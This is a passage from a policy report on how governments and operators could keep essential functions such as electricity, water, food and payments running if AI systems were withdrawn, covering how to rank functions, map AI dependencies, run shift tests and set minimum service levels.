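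Political and financial incentives also tend to make the lists longer. Designation can bring an industry free cybersecurity services and intelligence about threats, and states had a reason to nominate assets when officials used the list to award grants. Some proposed additions are rejected, as in 2024, when the Biden administration considered adding space and the bioeconomy as sectors and declined both. Still, because of these incentives, a function's presence on an official list doesn't prove that it needs a fallback.

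Firms may also cite their place on a list to seek exemptions. In March 2020 CISA published advice on which workers were essential during the pandemic. It had no legal force, but some states wrote it into their closure orders, and businesses cited it to stay open, sometimes over the objections of unions and local authorities. A firm facing an AI withdrawal order could likewise argue that it belongs to a critical sector and must keep its AI. Planners can decide in advance which functions should get more time.

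The last weakness is that officials drew up the lists without asking where AI does the work. Kolasky names six areas of risk that CISA used for its register. They include cyberattacks, pandemics and natural hazards, but not the deliberate removal of a technology. The update also counts dependence on skilled labour as a vulnerability. By that measure, a utility that replaces its pump operators with AI becomes less vulnerable, even though those operators were its fallback.

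A later executive order, issued in 2023, told the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of using AI there, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agency could carry out that assessment by considering only what AI might break, not whether the sector could manage without it.

A planner can deal with the first two weaknesses by cutting the list, and with the last by tracing where each function depends on AI. Before either step, each entry needs restating as something that particular people receive. This often means merging entries or splitting them, as in these examples:

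| Official entry | Restated as a function | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Generate, transmit and distribute electricity (three US functions) | Electricity reaches homes, hospitals and waterworks | A fallback for one stage is useless if another stops |
| Provide medical care (US function) | Emergency treatment; routine treatment | Routine appointments can wait much longer |
| Water and wastewater (US sector) | Drinking water reaches the tap; sewage leaves homes and is made safe | One can fail while the other continues |
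| Chemicals (US sector) | Waterworks receive chlorine; hospitals receive medical gases | Much of the industry's other output can pause |
| Information technology (US sector) | No separate function | Other functions use it, so it belongs in the study of what they depend on |

### The proposal to designate AI itself

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making AI the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector. The group's paper *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. This includes models, data centres and specialised chips.

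The report applies four tests that CISA proposed in 2021 for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector must provide common functions to the economy, government or society, and disrupting it must be debilitating. Existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must be likely to benefit from the coordination that designation brings. The group argues that AI passes all four. Many services rely on a few models, so one compromised model could cause failures across several sectors. Attackers have also begun to strike the buildings that house AI, including Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked in March 2026.

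The first test has a problem, which came up when the government declined to designate space. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and the same is true of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that existing regulators cover space but nobody has comparable authority over AI, and that AI faces unusual threats, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Those are reasonable grounds for giving an agency the job of protecting AI companies, but they don't make AI a function for the purposes of fallback planning, because households need water regardless of what schedules the pumps.

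Others doubt the proposal for different reasons. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead, though he thinks the most capable models will one day count as critical infrastructure in some form (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Unnamed sources quoted in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) fear that designation would mainly increase surveillance of AI's critics.

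The main problem for a fallback planner is that protecting AI from failure does not help people manage without it. An AI service that works 99.99 percent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. A utility could reasonably accept that risk and keep no spare operators. But that figure applies only if everyone wants the service to keep running. If a government orders the service to stop because the model is dangerous, stronger locks and backup generators at the data centre will not help the utility.

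A fallback covers the loss of AI whether the cause is an attack or a government order. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an attack on the specialised electrical equipment serving an AI data centre could shut it down for months. A utility that can run its pumps without AI for three months could cope with either event. The group makes recommendations on security standards, information sharing, incident reporting and research, but does not recommend that users of AI keep such a fallback.

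Protection might even make withdrawal harder, because the more reliable AI becomes, the weaker the case for paying people to practise working without it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. Kolasky signed CISA's 2021 update on the functions.

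Designating AI as critical infrastructure could also change how officials weigh a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. If AI had that status, switching off a model might count as such a disruption even when no one lost water or power. An AI company could then cite the status as a reason to keep its model running.

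A fallback planner could use one part of the proposal, which asks CISA and the government's standards institute to classify AI systems partly by the sector that uses them and their possible effect on human health and safety. If the agencies also recorded which functions use each model, a regulator about to withdraw a model could see which waterworks and hospitals to warn. Congress or the President could order this record without designating AI as a sector, and could also require operators of essential functions to show that those functions can run without AI.

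## Cutting the list by how soon and how badly people are harmed

A planner who restates the official entries as functions still has several dozen of them, and no government is likely to pay for a fallback for each one. Continuity planners shorten such lists by estimating how long each activity can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable, then dropping whatever can wait until the emergency is over. US federal agencies do this under government directives, and companies in many countries do it under the international standard ISO 22301. Both methods mainly measure harm to an organisation, so a planner has to adapt them to measure harm to the public.

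### How the US government ranks its own work

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the continuity rules for federal agencies. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), a directive that replaced one from 2017, sorts essential work into three ranks:

| Rank | Question that admits a function | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| National essential function | Is it one of the federal government's eight overarching responsibilities? | The President, through national policy |
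| Primary mission essential function | Must an agency perform it continuously to keep a national essential function going? | An interagency board recommends, and the National Continuity Coordinator approves |
| Mission essential function | Does it directly accomplish the agency's legal mission, and would that mission fail or seriously degrade if the work waited until after the emergency? | The agency's leaders |

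The eight national functions are preserving constitutional government, providing visible leadership, defending the country, maintaining foreign relations, protecting the homeland, responding to attacks and other incidents, stabilising the economy, and providing federal services for health, safety and welfare.

An agency works upwards from the bottom row. It lists the main tasks the law gives it and strikes out whatever can wait until after the emergency. Its leaders approve the rest as mission essential functions. If a national function depends on any of these continuing without interruption, the agency proposes them for the middle rank. Some agencies have none to propose. Agencies repeat the review every two years.

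Each essential function also gets a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest it can stop before the harm to the mission becomes unacceptable. Some functions can tolerate no downtime and others can tolerate a lot, according to a companion directive, FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024). An agency must also have all its essential functions running within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan, and must sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume.

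The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) uses similar ranks for its colleges and divisions. Its *COOP Training Continuous Performance of Essential Functions* (2023) counts the 12 hours from the disruption rather than from when the plan is activated. This rule is better for an AI withdrawal, because a manager who hopes the model will be back that night may delay activating the plan.

Thirty days would have covered the 19-day withdrawal of June 2026, but it is much shorter than the three months suggested earlier as a starting point for lifeline functions. The test of whether work can wait "until after an emergency" also assumes that the emergency will end. If a withdrawal has no known end, a planner has to ask whether each function can wait for the whole planning period.

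A planner for the whole economy can reuse the federal questions but not the resulting list. Federal agencies don't deliver most of the country's tap water, so water delivery would not be on their list. The tax agency could easily list tax collection because its mission would fail otherwise, even though households could go months without paying tax and come to no harm. The planner should ask whether people would suffer serious and lasting harm if the function stopped.

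These rules may change. The 2024 directives rest on a continuity policy from 2016, but the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) refers to a newer one dated 19 January 2025, President Biden's last full day in office. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), the March order that began the review of infrastructure policy, also covers the newer continuity policy. It described the national and primary functions, along with the 55 National Critical Functions, as "overlapping and overbroad" and requested changes to them.

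The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the order called for, came out late, in June 2026. It contains no new list of functions and still only promises the risk register. It also calls for realistic assessments of risk in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Some officials might count the loss of AI among those scenarios, even though the Anthropic withdrawal happened the same month.

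### Business impact analysis, step by step

Companies usually shorten their lists with a business impact analysis. Behaviour Group's *ISO 22301*, a training firm's guide to the standard, describes this as identifying an organisation's priority activities by assessing how the effects of a disruption develop over time. A water utility could do it as follows:

1. List the activities behind each service, such as treatment, pumping and billing.
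2. Choose which kinds of harm count, such as illness, lost revenue and legal penalties, and decide how much of each is unacceptable.
3. Estimate the harm if an activity stops for an hour, a day, a week and a month.
4. Mark the point at which the harm becomes unacceptable. This is the maximum tolerable period of disruption.
5. Set an earlier target for restarting the activity, called the recovery time objective.
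6. Set the lowest acceptable output during the disruption, called the minimum business continuity objective.
7. List the staff, equipment, data and suppliers that the activity needs to meet these targets.

PECB's *Key definitions used in ISO 22301 and ISO 22313* gives the example of a bank that sets a maximum tolerable period of 12 hours for disruption to its online payments. After that, customers' losses may become critical and regulators may take action. The bank might aim to restart payments within four hours, so that it has time to try again if the first attempt fails.

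The last step can be as specific as a sample entry in FEMA's directive, which calls for four licensed civil engineers with security clearance and experience inspecting roads and bridges, at the alternate site within eight hours. A utility could write a similar entry for operators who can run the pumps without AI.

All three measures have an equivalent for a whole economy:

| Measure | In one organisation | For a whole economy |
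|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable period of disruption | Time until the damage becomes unacceptable to the organisation | Time to harm, counting harm to the public |
| Recovery time objective | Target time for restarting the activity | Target time for having the fallback running |
| Minimum business continuity objective | The lowest output that lets the organisation achieve its business objectives, as BSI (2024), the British standards body, explains | The minimum service level |

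ISO 22301 defines business continuity as the ability to keep delivering "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity", as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Business continuity*. The three measures cover how soon the service must return and at what level, but the planner still has to add the planning period, which is how long the fallback must keep the service at that level.

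A planner can't get national figures by averaging individual firms' figures. A video streaming company might lose subscribers after a day's outage and set its tolerable period at a few hours, although nobody would be hurt. The bank's 12 hours may be too long for the economy. That period may be tolerable when one bank fails, because its customers can use another bank's card in the meantime, but if every bank lost its payment system in the same withdrawal, harm could begin sooner.

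FEMA's version of the analysis also asks how likely each threat is. Agencies rate likelihood, vulnerability and impact, typically from 1 to 5, and multiply them:

risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

Suppose an agency rates an AI withdrawal as very unlikely but devastating, which gives 1 × 5 × 5 = 25. A frequent local power cut that the agency handles fairly well might score 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 and rank higher. Comparing these scores may help divide a budget between hazards. But once a planner has chosen a withdrawal to prepare for, its likelihood is the same for every function and can't help rank them. FEMA's sample impact scale doesn't help much either, because it measures how badly the agency's work is disrupted rather than how many people suffer.

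### Criteria for ranking functions

Five criteria are more useful for a whole economy:

- **Time to harm.** This should allow for the stocks that people and firms really hold. A tap can run dry today without anyone going thirsty until tomorrow.
- **The number of people affected.** This includes people who never use the service directly, such as patients in a hospital that has run out of water.
- **Whether the harm can be undone.** A bank can refund a late-payment fee, but nobody can reverse a death or replant a field after the season has passed.
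- **Whether people can wait or substitute.** A substitute counts only if it works when everyone needs it at once. Bottled water can supply one town for a week, but probably not a whole country.
- **How many other functions stop too.** Campbell County, Kentucky, notes in a planning document that electricity and communications rely on each other, and that waterworks need deliveries of chemicals and, in a power cut, generator fuel.

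Giving each function a score out of five on every criterion and adding up the scores can rank the functions in the wrong order. For example, oxygen for patients at home might score 5 for speed, 1 for the number of people affected, 5 for irreversible harm, 5 for the lack of a substitute and 1 for its effect on other functions, a total of 17. Payments might score 3, 5, 2, 3 and 5, a total of 18. Payments would rank above oxygen, even though some oxygen patients could die within hours.

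A safer method is to keep a function on the list if it meets two conditions:

1. Its time to harm is shorter than the planning period.
2. Its loss would cause serious harm that people can't avoid or later undo, or would stop another function on the list.

The planner then ranks the remaining functions by time to harm. Where the times are similar, functions whose failure would stop the most others come first. The number of people affected helps to set the size of the fallback, but a function should stay on the list even if that number is small. A planner can protect a small group cheaply by treating its suppliers as critical customers, who keep their supply when others lose it.

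### Two existing short lists

FEMA has its own short list for disaster response, the community lifelines, which FEMA introduced in February 2019. There are eight:

- safety and security
- food, hydration and shelter
- health and medical
- energy
- communications
- transportation
- hazardous materials
- water systems

FEMA originally had seven lifelines, and its *Community Lifelines* (2023) lists water systems as a separate one. FEMA's *Community Lifelines* puts these services first because the rest of society can function once they are stable. A lifeline must also be essential to health and safety or to economic security. According to FEMA's *Community Lifelines* (2021), a lifeline is stable when survivors are receiving basic services, even by temporary means. This is close to a minimum service level, but it does not specify a quantity.

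The lifelines are designed for disasters such as hurricanes, when neighbouring states can send help. They may be unable to do so if AI is withdrawn nationally. Hazardous materials are on the list partly because accidents with them are dangerous, so a fallback might only need to shut a chemical plant down safely, not keep it producing.

The Institute for Security and Technology chose its life-safety functions for the Fragile Foundations Sprint, which began on 3 September 2026 and runs until 10 December. The sprint aims to help small and rural operators withstand cyberattacks, including those that use AI. Its list has nine entries, which combine 14 of the 55 National Critical Functions:

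- electricity generation, transmission and distribution
- water supply and wastewater
- medical care and access to medical records
- public safety
- emergency preparation and management
- food for people and animals
- rail transport of cargo and passengers
- pipelines
- fixed-line networks and internet connections

The institute says it selected these functions because they are the most immediately critical to human health and safety. It doesn't explain individual choices, and some are open to question. The list includes rail but not road transport, although lorries carry food to most shops. It also includes fixed-line networks but not mobile ones. A working group is studying how the loss of one function affects others and may revise the list.

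The two lists also differ on payments. The institute leaves them out, while FEMA includes finance within its communications lifeline. Payments meet the second condition above, because people who can't pay for food may go hungry even when the shops are full. A planner who counts only direct danger to life would agree with the institute.

### Ranking eight functions

The table below applies the criteria to eight functions. It assumes that each function stops completely nationwide, because a separate test covers whether removing AI would stop it. The times are rough judgements that planners should replace with local evidence.

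| Function | Time to harm | Who comes to harm | How people could cope | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hours | People who use medical equipment at home, then almost everyone | Batteries and generators at some sites | Water pumping, telephones, card payments and much else |
| Communications | Hours | Anyone who needs an ambulance or fire engine | Radios and messengers, for a few users | Payments, repair work and coordination of the grid |
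| Hospital care | Minutes to hours | Emergency and intensive-care patients | Routine patients can wait | Few other functions |
| Drinking water | One to three days | Almost everyone | Bottles and tankers, in small areas | Hospitals, firefighting and food processing |
| Food distribution | About a week | Almost everyone, starting with those who have little at home | Stocks in homes and shops | Eventually most work, as staff go hungry |
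| Payments | One to two weeks | People with little cash or food at home | Cash and shop credit | Sales of food, fuel and medicine |
| Tax collection | About six months | People who rely on public services | Governments can borrow and collect later | Public services, if borrowing fails |
| Streaming video | Never | Nobody | Other entertainment | Nothing essential |

A three-month planning period cuts the list between payments and tax collection, keeping the first six functions and removing the other two.

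Electricity ranks first even though some hospital patients would die sooner without care. The times in the top three rows are all so short that the order depends on how each function affects the others, and a hospital can't work for long without electricity. Payments rank below food because losing them harms people mainly by preventing them from buying things such as food. A household that can't pay can still eat the food it has at home, just as it could if deliveries stopped.

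The number of users is a poor guide to which functions need a fallback. On a typical evening, streaming video may have far more users than hospitals have patients, but all of those users can do something else if the service stops.

If a tax agency also pays benefits, the planner should treat those payments as a separate function, because a family might need the money within days.

### Payroll, fertiliser and other functions with deadlines

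A week without payroll does little harm, but a month does serious harm because many workers will have missed a rent payment. A ten-day withdrawal of AI can delay wages by about ten days at most, so payroll can stay off the list for a ten-day withdrawal but belongs on the list for a three-month one. Its fallback can be simple, since an employer can repeat last month's payments and correct the errors later, as long as it keeps a copy of the payment file outside the AI system and the banks can still process it.

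Fertiliser is harder to place because how soon a stoppage causes harm depends on when it begins. Under FEMA's directive, an organisation need not perform an essential function continuously, but must perform it when it is required. If farmers need fertiliser by 1 April, and making and delivering it takes six weeks, production has to restart by 18 February. A stoppage that begins on 1 January can therefore last 48 days, while one that begins on 1 May, after planting, can last more than nine months.

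The harm becomes unavoidable well before anyone notices it. A farmer who misses the spring application may not see a poor harvest until late summer, and shoppers may not see higher prices until after that. For functions like this, a planner should measure time to harm up to the last date on which restarting would still prevent the loss:

time to harm = date of need − time to make and deliver − date the function stops

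With a three-month planning period, a withdrawal that begins on or after about 20 November could last past 18 February and damage the spring crop. Fertiliser therefore belongs on the list only from late November until planting is over. The November and February dates move earlier if factories need the whole winter to make enough fertiliser, and later if there is a stockpile. A large enough stockpile could keep fertiliser off the list altogether.

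### How the planning period changes the list

A longer planning period adds functions to the list that a short withdrawal would barely affect. Where the time to harm is a range, using the shorter figure is safer, because spending money on an unnecessary fallback is better than lacking one that may have prevented deaths.

| Planning period | Functions that join the list |
|---|---|
| Three days | Electricity, communications, emergency hospital care, drinking water |
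| Ten days | Food distribution, payments |
| Three months | Payroll, chlorine for waterworks that hold two weeks' stock, fertiliser if the deadline is near |
| One year | Tax collection, utility billing, fertiliser whatever the season |

Chlorine is on the three-month list because of the second condition. The waterworks will run out of it, although few people need chlorine delivered to them directly. After the first cut, a planner should therefore check what each remaining function would run short of during the planning period, add the functions that supply those things, and repeat the check for the added functions.

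The table uses the same planning period for every function, which is good enough for a first estimate. But functions that are quick to rebuild have shorter planning periods, and some need no fallback. A tax agency that took two weeks to decide to rebuild and four months to do the work would be collecting tax again before the harm begins at six months, even if AI never returned.

If the agency had scrapped its old software and dismissed the staff who knew it, rebuilding might take a year. The agency would need a fallback from the sixth month until the rebuilding was finished, but it would not have to keep one ready beforehand. If the fallback took two months to set up, the agency would have to start setting it up by the end of the fourth month of the withdrawal. A planner can set a similar start date for other functions below the cut, and keep standing fallbacks only for functions whose loss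 would cause harm before a new fallback could be ready.

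## Finding where a function depends on AI

Serious harm would follow if electricity, drinking water or any other function still on the list stopped. But a function needs a fallback for AI only if removing AI would stop it or push its output below the minimum service level. To find out, a planner can list the AI systems each function relies on, grade how hard each system would be to replace, then switch the systems off for a shift and measure how much of the service people still receive.

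### Shelby's method for financial firms

In July 2026, Shelby published a method for UK financial firms to carry out the first two steps. Regulators already require these firms to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption.

The firm starts by listing every AI component behind each service in a register. The firm may have built a component itself, bought it inside another product or used it online through a model provider. Registers often have gaps, partly because the staff who check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share records with the staff who plan for disruption.

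The firm then grades each component on two axes. Criticality is how much the component contributes to the service, and so how badly its failure would disrupt it. Substitutability is how easily the firm could deliver the service without the component, using the three grades introduced earlier: substitutable, degradable and irreducible. Together they give four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
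|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan for losing the provider, and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and practise the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure the component does not spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

A component of low criticality that has a manual alternative would also fit in Tier 4.

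Shelby applies the tiers to a firm that uses a large language model to answer customers' first queries. Criticality is high, but the firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to handle the queries, so the dependence is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. The main risk is that the firm cuts the contact centre to save money, which would move the dependence towards Tier 1 without any change to the software.

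In another example, a firm stops using fixed rules to monitor its transactions and uses a machine-learning model instead. If it has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to monitor transactions without AI, the dependence is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Maintaining a set of rules would make the dependence degradable.

The monitoring example also shows why a planner has to check that a service is correct as well as running. Shelby warns that a model can get steadily worse while still answering on time. A fallback can also run on time and give wrong results. If the old rules let nearly every fraudulent payment through, the fallback would have failed even though payments kept flowing.

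### Changes needed for a whole economy

A national planner has to rate criticality by how much harm withdrawing the AI would do to the public. A customer-service assistant can get a low rating if customers can still pay for food without it, even though it matters a great deal to the firm. Transaction monitoring gets a high rating if banks would have to stop payments without it.

Tier 2 also needs splitting because it includes both second AI providers and manual processes. In a wide withdrawal only the manual process is left, so a component that was substitutable may turn out to be irreducible. The register should give each component one grade for a narrow withdrawal and another for the widest withdrawal in the plan.

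The replacement also has to work when everyone needs it at once. Suppose ten water utilities each plan to hire six operators from the same contractor, which employs 20. Each plan works if only one utility loses its AI, but if all ten lose it together, the contractor can fully staff only three.

Finally, the replacement has to last for the whole planning period, which a contact centre running on overtime may not.

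### Four kinds of reliance, and a test for each

A register shows where the AI is, but not how much of the work people could still do. Operators use AI in very different ways. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists uses that range from dashboards for industrial control systems to managing electrical load in real time. For fallback planning, it helps to distinguish four kinds of reliance:

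| Kind of reliance | Example | Test for one shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises and a person acts | A model recommends which power plants to start, and an operator decides | Hide the recommendations |
| AI acts and a person can override it | An AI system sets pump speeds while an operator watches | Have the operator set all the speeds |
| AI acts and nobody is left who could do it | The same system runs pumps after the operators have gone | Ask who would take over, and have them try on a simulator |
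| AI sits inside a supplier's product | A maintenance package sends its data to an outside model | Have the supplier disable the AI, or block the connection |

Each test measures degraded capacity by comparing output on a shift without AI to output on a similar shift with it. A water utility should choose a busy shift, check water quality as well as quantity, and have engineers ready to switch the AI back on.

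**AI advises and a person acts.** ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes this arrangement on the Texas grid, where machine learning can give operators real-time insights and recommendations. Without the advice, operators would probably be slower or more cautious, but they can still run the grid. The test would show whether long use of the recommendations has left them unable to decide without them.

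**AI acts and a person can override it.** Overriding one bad decision is much easier than making every decision. Suppose an AI system adjusts pumps at 40 sites every five minutes, or 480 decisions an hour, and an operator can make 60 an hour. Matching the AI would take eight operators. One operator would be enough if each site were adjusted only once an hour, and the test shows how much water the utility would deliver that way.

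**AI acts and nobody is left who could do it.** Switching off the AI in a live test could cut off the water supply, so the first test should use a simulator or one isolated site. If the utility can't name anyone to take over, degraded capacity is zero until it finds and trains someone. A utility can reach this point by not replacing people who retire. Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* reports that 30 percent of the US water workforce is expected to retire by 2030.

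**A supplier's product may use AI.** Blocking the product's internet connection reveals a model that runs elsewhere, but not a small one installed on the equipment. To find an installed model, the operator needs the supplier to state in writing which tasks use AI and what the product does without it. The product may fall back on simple settings or stop working.

After testing each component separately, the operator should run a shift without any of the systems that the planned withdrawal would remove. Two experienced employees might be able to replace either the pump scheduler or the chemical dosing system, but not both. Both fallbacks would pass separate tests even though they rely on the same two people. A single shift can't show whether staff and stocks would last for months, so passing the combined test shows only that a way of working without AI exists.

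*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure and matches them to sectors by task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences. These modes govern AI while it is working, so they do not replace a test with the AI switched off. But Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that AI struggles with cascading failures and crises unlike anything in its training. If so, operators may need their manual skills in an emergency even if nobody has withdrawn the AI.

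### Dependencies that a single operator can't see

An operator can test everything it owns and still miss some of its dependence on AI.

Shelby gives the example of a firm that relies on one model provider for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the software that analyses documents when new customers join. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the provider withdrew. The same can happen across a country, where many operators may use the same provider but each sees only its own contract. Shelby leaves open how to connect firms' own assessments with a view of the whole sector.

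A regulator could start by collecting the registers and sorting them by provider. It should then add up the people served under each provider, because 50 small utilities that use one model may matter less than two large ones that use another. The regulator also needs to know which provider each operator would switch to, in case most of them name the same one.

A function may also depend on AI further up its supply chain. A waterworks with no AI of its own might buy chlorine from a distributor whose haulage firm plans its routes with software that calls an outside model. If the model is withdrawn, the chlorine may arrive late or not at all. Tracing every supplier would take too long, so the planner can limit the search to the supplies that the earlier check found would run short, and require each supplier to ask its own suppliers the same questions.

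The backup may run on AI too. The contact centre in Shelby's example would be a poor fallback if its staff looked up answers with a tool built on the same model as the assistant. Manual pump operation has the same weakness if an AI system schedules and dispatches the crews. The shift test reveals this only if the tester also switches off the AI in the backup.

### AI needs power, water and networks too

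In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI runs in data centres, which need electricity and water, and it needs telecommunications networks to carry its data. Electricity, water and telecommunications operators are in turn starting to use AI.

This can create a loop. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a data centre that hosts the AI a grid operator uses to plan repairs. The repairs then take longer, which leaves the data centre without power for longer. Generators at the data centre can keep the AI running until their fuel runs out. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns more generally that disruption at data centres could set off failures across other critical systems.

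The register should therefore record where each model runs, and which grid, water supply and network serve that site. At least one way of restarting the electricity supply should work without AI. The loop matters less in a planned withdrawal, because the AI will be shut down anyway. If a government switches off whole data centres, it also frees power and water for other users. But a sudden large fall in demand can destabilise a grid, so the grid operator needs to know the shutdown time in advance.

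Pendleton and colleagues think AI is already deeply embedded in core operations, and describe it as "becoming essential" to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that the stakes are higher now because the failure of an AI-enabled control system could cut off power or water.

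They want governments and companies to apply established resilience standards and practices to AI now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They expect AI investment to have enough momentum to absorb the extra cost, but only for a limited time. Kolasky's separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on. Mapping would be most useful to a fallback planner, since it would help to find the loops.

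### How much infrastructure runs on AI today

The survey figures suggest much less reliance on AI than the Carnegie paper does, although they mostly describe office work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) use a Census Bureau survey to report that about 18 percent of US businesses used AI in April 2026, and that about 22 percent would be using it by the autumn if businesses followed their plans.

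The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* cites an earlier figure from the same survey, about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from asking about AI in producing goods or services to asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the difference doesn't mean that use nearly doubled in a few months.

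Among US businesses that use AI, 52 percent use it for sales and marketing, 45 percent for strategy and business development, and 41 percent for IT. Distribution, production and sourcing, which are the closest to what a fallback must keep running, are among the functions least likely to use it. Two thirds of the firms say AI only helps with tasks and doesn't replace any. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent have replaced only a small number.

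According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 34 percent of European electricity and utility companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20 percent of all companies. The share was generally below 12 percent in transport and storage, and over 60 percent in information and communication, which includes both telecommunications providers and software developers. These figures count any use of AI, so a power company that uses it only to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it to control turbines. The most common use across all companies was text mining, such as analysing written documents, at around 12 percent.

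None of these surveys measures how often AI controls a physical process. Most of the evidence on that comes from people who work with operators. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that electric grids, factories and other sites are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where software reads sensors and adjusts equipment. Some operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs the industrial-security firm Dragos and sees many such sites, but also sells the monitoring that the article recommends. The article doesn't give a count of sites using AI this way. Reddy and Cheng, of the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Accenture, also describe AI as entering the "operating core" of power systems.

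The closest available figure is for the security of industrial control systems. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7 percent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for security, but only 7.9 percent had deployed it for several security tasks. Both sponsors sell security products, and the survey covers AI that detects intruders, not AI that runs the plant. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason to distrust any survey that counts planned use as actual use.

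On this evidence, most essential functions would probably still run if AI disappeared today, though office work would be slower and some costs would rise. The Minneapolis Fed calls business use of AI "largely experimental". Lee asks whether operators could work manually or on older systems if an AI product vanished overnight. Most probably could, because those systems and the people who use them are still in place.

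This is a judgement about the average operator, and there are reasons for caution. Firms may not know about the AI inside products they buy. A survey counts a grid operator that serves millions of people as one business, just as it counts a bakery. Some managers may not think of a forecasting model that has run for ten years as AI, although the widest withdrawal would remove it.

A planner should run the tests before paying for new fallbacks, and expect many functions to pass. For those, the main cost is keeping the staff and equipment that let them pass. It makes sense to test payments and communications first, because the most firms use AI there, then electricity, and water later. An operator should repeat the test whenever it lets AI act without approval, retires an older control system or cuts the staff who could run the function by hand.

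## Setting the level: full replacement or a survival minimum

Suppose a shift without AI shows that a utility can deliver 60 percent of its normal output. Whether that is enough depends on the minimum service level, and planners can set one in three ways:

- **Full replacement.** The fallback delivers as much as the function did with AI.
- **A defined minimum.** The fallback delivers a smaller, fixed amount that prevents serious and lasting harm.
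- **A minimum that rises with time.** The fallback starts near the survival level and delivers more as the weeks pass.

Hospitals face a similar choice when they buy a backup generator. A generator that can power the whole building keeps every department running through a power cut. A smaller one runs the operating theatres and intensive care while the other departments wait. A hospital with the smaller generator might also arrange to hire a second one if the power stays off for more than a few days.

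Most of the published proposals favour a defined minimum, but they disagree about who should set it and in what units.

### Proposals for a defined minimum

The legal duty that Perez proposes for hospitals, banks and utilities would set a minimum level of service for each sector, rather than require them to restore a service to its earlier level. The minimums would differ because an interruption does more harm in some sectors than in others. Perez takes the approach from climate law, where planners assume that some harm will happen and prepare to withstand it. The authority that orders a shutdown would need a fallback too, so that it could still act without the systems it had stopped.

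A rule would have to be more exact than Perez's examples. One example is enough service to triage patients, but triage only means sorting patients by urgency, so a hospital could meet that standard without treating anyone.

New Zealand law requires utilities to operate "to the fullest possible extent" in an emergency, even at a reduced level. NEMA, the country's emergency management agency, points out that the law contains no mechanism for setting that level. Communities and utilities that depend on the service therefore don't know how much to expect. A company that delivered 10 percent could say that was the fullest extent possible. Chapman Tripp's *Bill to sharpen emergency management* describes a bill that would have required infrastructure companies to set emergency levels of service in advance. TCF, the telecommunications industry body, supported the bill's aims but doubted that this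 part would work.

A more measurable version came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised President Biden. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) called for "minimum viable delivery objectives" in every critical infrastructure sector. These would apply whatever caused the failure, and they would include two limits:

- Bounded impact limits how many people can lose a service and for how long. PCAST's example is that no more than 50,000 people will be without electricity, water or food for more than seven days.
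- Bounded failure limits how far a single failure can spread. One way to measure it is the longest time that operators would need to rebuild everything affected.

An outsider can check the first limit, but the example would permit a lot of harm. It would allow ten million people to lose their water for six days, although people come to harm within one to three days. It also sets no minimum amount of water for people who still have a service. A planner could fix both problems by choosing a period shorter than the time to harm and adding a minimum amount per person.

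The second limit matters for AI because many operators may share one model. If its withdrawal stops the pumps, the chlorine deliveries and the repair crews at the same time, each may fail even though it has a fallback for losing either of the others alone.

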